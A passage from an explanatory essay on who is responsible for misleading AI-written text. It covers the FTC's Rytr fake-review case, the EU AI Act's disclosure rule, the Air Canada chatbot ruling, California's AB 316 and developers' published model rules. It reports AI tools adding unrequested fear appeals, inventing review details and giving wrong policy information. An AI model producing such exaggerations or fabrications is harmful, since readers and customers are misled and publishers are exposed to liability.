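The developer has the weakest connection to the requested threat. A model that refused to mention deaths would also fail a campaign whose notes include a doctor's estimate of them, and the model often can't verify the estimate. The case against the developer is stronger when nobody requested the framing. If model B uses fear appeals in 30 percent of neutral emails, anyone can find this out by generating a few hundred emails, and the developer is in the best position to change it. Röttger and colleagues showed that a selection step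 alone can halve the extra extremity in AI drafts, so a developer can't easily claim that nothing could be done.

Developers can't test every use in advance, and a tendency to stress danger might be harmful in fundraising but useful in flood warnings. Developers are therefore most responsible for defaults that appear across many kinds of writing or that users have already reported.

Many real requests fall between the two versions. A worker who types "make it urgent" should expect some pressure on the reader, but perhaps not a prediction of deaths. A worker who has seen the tool turn "urgent" into "deadly" many times, however, should expect it to do so again.

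The colleague who fixed the donation link also had a chance to stop the phrase. If asked to approve the email, the colleague had a duty to read the third paragraph and is responsible for letting the phrase through, but not if asked only to repair the link.

### Whether review is a real safeguard

Holding the publisher responsible assumes that somebody checks the draft, but writers in the UK experiments seldom edited the AI's paragraphs, even after a warning. A developer or operator who knows this can foresee that most of a model's exaggerations will reach readers. On this argument, telling users to review the output protects the company more than the public.

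Evidence that people rarely check is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't excuse publishers for making them. The campaign has the notes and its supporters don't, so only the campaign can easily check the text against them. Checking one alarming sentence takes a minute or two.

Both arguments can be right, because one party's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce the other's. The campaign can be fully responsible for sending an unchecked email while the developer is also responsible for a default it knew about.

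A careful reviewer can find a prediction of deaths and look for its source, but will find it much harder to notice that an email sounds slightly surer than the notes or leaves out the hospital's loss of surgeons. The publisher's duty to check therefore works well for specific false claims but less well for a tone spread across the whole text. For tone, more depends on the companies that can measure it over thousands of drafts.

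### The complaint against Rytr

A US case tested how far a company must answer for what its writing tool adds. Rytr sells an AI service with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021, one of them generated testimonials and reviews. The user entered keywords or a product title, chose a tone and a level of "creativity", and received up to three drafts. A subscription with unlimited text cost $29 a month.

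In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, issued a complaint against Rytr. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of RYTR LLC*, the reviews Rytr's tool generated contained specific and often material details that had "no relation to the user's input" and would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them.

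A Rytr review is much easier to trace than the hospital email. If a user types only "dog shampoo" and Rytr writes that the dog's coat stayed soft for two weeks, that detail came from Rytr's system, because the user didn't supply it. If the user has never tried the shampoo, the review is false from the start.

The FTC charged that Rytr gave its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others, a legal theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping someone else to deceive. It also charged that it was unfair to sell a service that could produce endless reviews without regard to accuracy. Dissenting commissioner Melissa Holyoak's statement in the Federal Register (2024) lists the complaint's figures on heavy use: 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 draft reviews, 114 had generated over 1,000, and 630 had generated over 100.

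Rytr settled, and the FTC approved the final consent order in December 2024 by three votes to two. The order banned the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. The ban lasts 20 years, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

The FTC's Rytr order lasted about a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the order on 22 December 2025 by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent. One of the 2024 dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, had by then become chairman.

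### The arguments about Rytr

The case for the original order is that the tool was far more useful for faking reviews than for writing honest ones. An honest customer needs only one review of a product and already knows what happened, while the tool would invent the experience and do so thousands of times. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC concluded that the feature had little or no legitimate use. Consumer Reports supported the settlement, arguing that dishonest sellers could easily use the tool to produce fake reviews in bulk. After the FTC dropped the order, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the agency of putting technology companies' profits over people.

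The dissenters thought the FTC had confused a tool with its misuse. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces supplier liability to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had falsely labelled its products as wool and sold them to shops that knew the labels were wrong. The company hadn't deceived the shops, but it was liable because it had supplied the false labels that deceived the public.

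Ferguson argues that Rytr was different because customers could use its tool to write honest reviews. By the FTC's reasoning, he says, the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards would also be liable, since someone might use any of them to deceive. He accepts that a supplier of a tool with lawful uses can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the tool to break the law. In an earlier case, a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company, knew the company was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

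Holyoak objected that the complaint treated drafts as finished reviews. She asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to post them blindly. The FTC also had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of this reasoning. It describes three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that others pass on.
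- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive.

According to the order, the complaint fitted none of them. The unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint did not show that substantial injury to consumers was likely or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits.

The complaint did not cite a single published review, which was a serious weakness. The FTC could count only drafts. Some of the heavy users may have been marketing agencies testing the tool, and some may never have posted anything, even though heavy use looks suspicious.

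The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't add a claim about a dog's coat. According to the order, Rytr did not itself create deceptive marketing material, though its customers might have used the tool to do so. This treats the customer as the author of everything the tool writes, including details the customer never supplied. The original complaint attributed those details to the tool. Much of the disagreement about Rytr is therefore about attribution.

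Ferguson's other main argument was that people can start from an AI draft and remove what is wrong. The protection this gives depends on how often they do it. The UK writers seldom did, but they were giving opinions. Someone who has used a shampoo should find it easier to spot an invented detail about it.

No court ruled on either view. The FTC brought the case, settled it and then reversed itself, so later commissioners could return to the original position. Even under the current position, an operator has reason to look into complaints. Once it learns that a customer is publishing the tool's fabrications as fact, it comes closer to the third situation on the list.

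### Advertisers and AI-written claims

The two sides in the Rytr case disagreed about the toolmaker's responsibility, but much less about that of the person who publishes the text. Lina Khan, the FTC chair in 2024, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC to Settle Complaint Against Rytr for Enabling AI-Generated Reviews*. Under new leadership, the FTC dropped the order but promised to keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law.

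Ferguson's dissent sets out the test for deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, which roughly means that it could affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived.

None of these elements depends on who or what wrote the words. Suppose a private ambulance company, without evidence, advertises memberships with the line "families will die waiting." The line could persuade frightened people to join, so it is probably material. The company would be in the same position whether an employee requested the threat or the model supplied it. A log showing that nobody asked for it might affect how severely people judge the company, but the advertisement would be just as misleading.

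Slanted text can deceive by omission even when every sentence is true. An advertisement could accurately state the longer drive time to the emergency room but leave out that the company's own ambulances take just as long.

Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", which fits the ambulance advertisement much better than a political campaign's email. If the hospital campaign exaggerates a warning, the main harm to the campaign may be the loss of its supporters' trust.

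### The EU's disclosure rule

If the campaign were in the European Union, it might have to say that AI wrote the email. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule covers text published since 2 August 2026, even if a model wrote it before then.

The European Commission (2026) explains the terms in guidelines dated 20 July. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to subscribe. Informing the public includes giving opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services and public health. An email to forty thousand supporters about a hospital closure would probably meet all three conditions, though the campaign might argue that its mailing list is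 a closed group.

The rule does not cover ordinary advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The ambulance company's advertisement could therefore need a label, while one for garden chairs would not.

Under an exception to the rule, no label is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. The table applies this exception to the hospital email.

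| What happened before the email went out | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| A colleague fixed the donation link | No, because nobody examined the substance |
| A second AI checked the draft and a person corrected the grammar | No, because automated and superficial checks don't count |
| A knowledgeable staff member checked the claims and could have rejected the email | Yes, if the campaign also takes editorial responsibility |
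| A manager approved the email and an AI then rewrote a paragraph | No, because the AI changed the text after the review |

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

Under the exception, who takes responsibility for a text matters more than who or what wrote it. A reader of an unlabelled email can't tell whether AI wrote it, but can find someone who is responsible for it. An unreviewed AI draft that contains a fear appeal needs a label whether or not the worker asked for the appeal.

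The exception also has a weakness, because it depends on a review that outsiders can't see. A campaign could call a quick glance a review. A record of who checked which claim would help an honest campaign show that its review was real. The exception doesn't require the review to succeed either, so a knowledgeable reviewer could check the facts and still approve a one-sided email.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. Campaigns that use outside agencies also have to settle who applies the label. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises reviewing contracts so that they assign the labelling duty to whoever makes the decisions.

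The guidelines have a lower status than the Act. The European Commission approved them in draft and said they would apply only after it had formally adopted them in every official language. They are also a first interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts may interpret it differently.

A recent amendment to the AI Act gave the makers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI output. It didn't change the start date of the separate disclosure rule, which requires the campaign to tell readers about AI text.

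Another EU regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor. Like the exception for editorial responsibility, this tells readers who stands behind a message, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### Blaming the AI itself

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline's policy required passengers to apply before the flight. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

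A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. It found Air Canada "responsible for all the information on its website", whether a chatbot or an ordinary page supplied it. The chatbot had answered Moffatt with no employee in between. A campaign whose staff could read an email before sending it would have an even weaker claim that the software acted alone.

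California has since ruled out this defence. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a civil lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence of what caused the harm. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that it was narrower. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now explicitly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

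Suppose a customer in California sues the ambulance company over its warning. The company can't defend itself by saying that the model came up with the threat on its own. It could still argue any of the following:

- The customer had already decided to join before seeing the advertisement.
- Nobody could have foreseen that a request for a short advertisement would produce a prediction of deaths.
- The operator's hidden instruction to stress losses makes the operator partly at fault.

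Methods for tracing a framing are useful here too. Rerunning the prompt without the hidden instruction would help test the third argument, and a log would show whether the company had asked for the threat. The law prevents the company from blaming the model alone, but leaves open how the people and companies involved should share the fault.

The law's practical effect may be small. The Senate committee's analysis found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the defence, so the law mostly blocks an argument before it can succeed. It also creates no new duty, so the customer would still have to show that the company had done something wrong.

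Readers may be more willing than courts to blame the software. In Hohenstein and Jung's *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), people chatted through a messaging app, sometimes with AI-suggested replies. When the conversation went badly, they held their human partner less responsible if AI had been involved. The experiment used private messages rather than published text, so the result may not carry over to a fundraising email. If it does, a campaign could escape some of the blame by mentioning its AI tool, even when its own worker had asked for the threat.

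### What developers' own rules allow

The rules developers publish for how their models should behave show what a company has foreseen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) allows one-sided political writing on request if it is for a broad audience. If a user asks for a persuasive speech on why a candidate is the best choice, the model should write it.

The rules forbid content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Examples include a campaign advertisement that "plays on the fears of American Gen Z" about the Chinese Communist Party and a letter that uses a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Instead of that letter, the model should offer to write a persuasive one that isn't aimed at one person.

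This rule on political manipulation would normally allow the hospital email with "make it urgent", since it goes to supporters in general. It would not allow a political version that plays on the fears of elderly women in one district. The rule is mainly about targeting, so it depends on the audience and on whether the message exploits something about them. It can allow a frightening message for everybody but forbid a milder one for a single group, so it gives little protection against fear appeals as such. OpenAI may restrict exaggeration through its rules on honesty.

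OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise or correct the grammar of content it would otherwise refuse to write, as long as it adds no forbidden material. A worker could therefore paste in a manipulative letter and ask the model to fix the punctuation. The exception resembles the reasoning in the Rytr complaint because both separate what the user supplied from what the model added.

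The company's usage policies are stricter than its behaviour rules. According to the same document, the policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. The model may therefore write a persuasive speech for a candidate even though the policies forbid a campaign from using the service that way. The user is responsible for that breach, because the model usually can't tell whether a request comes from a student or a campaign office.

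Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states a more general aim, that Claude should be very helpful while staying honest and avoiding deception. A model that argues one side because the user asked for it can still be honest, since it isn't telling the user that the argument is its own view. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", and the blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example.

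This arrangement keeps the model honest with the worker, because both know that the text is one-sided. But the forty thousand supporters were not part of that exchange. They read "families will die waiting" as the campaign's sincere warning, and this does not prevent the email from misleading them. The arrangement also covers only what the worker requested. If the worker asked for a plain fundraising email and the model added a warning about deaths, that warning was not part of the role the worker gave the model.

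Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' own rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's. Both models are now old, and the scores are based on different rules, so they don't show which company's models were safer for political writing. The GPT-4.1 result weakens any claim by OpenAI that it could not have foreseen manipulative political text from the model, because the company had written a rule against it and outsiders could measure how often the model broke that rule.
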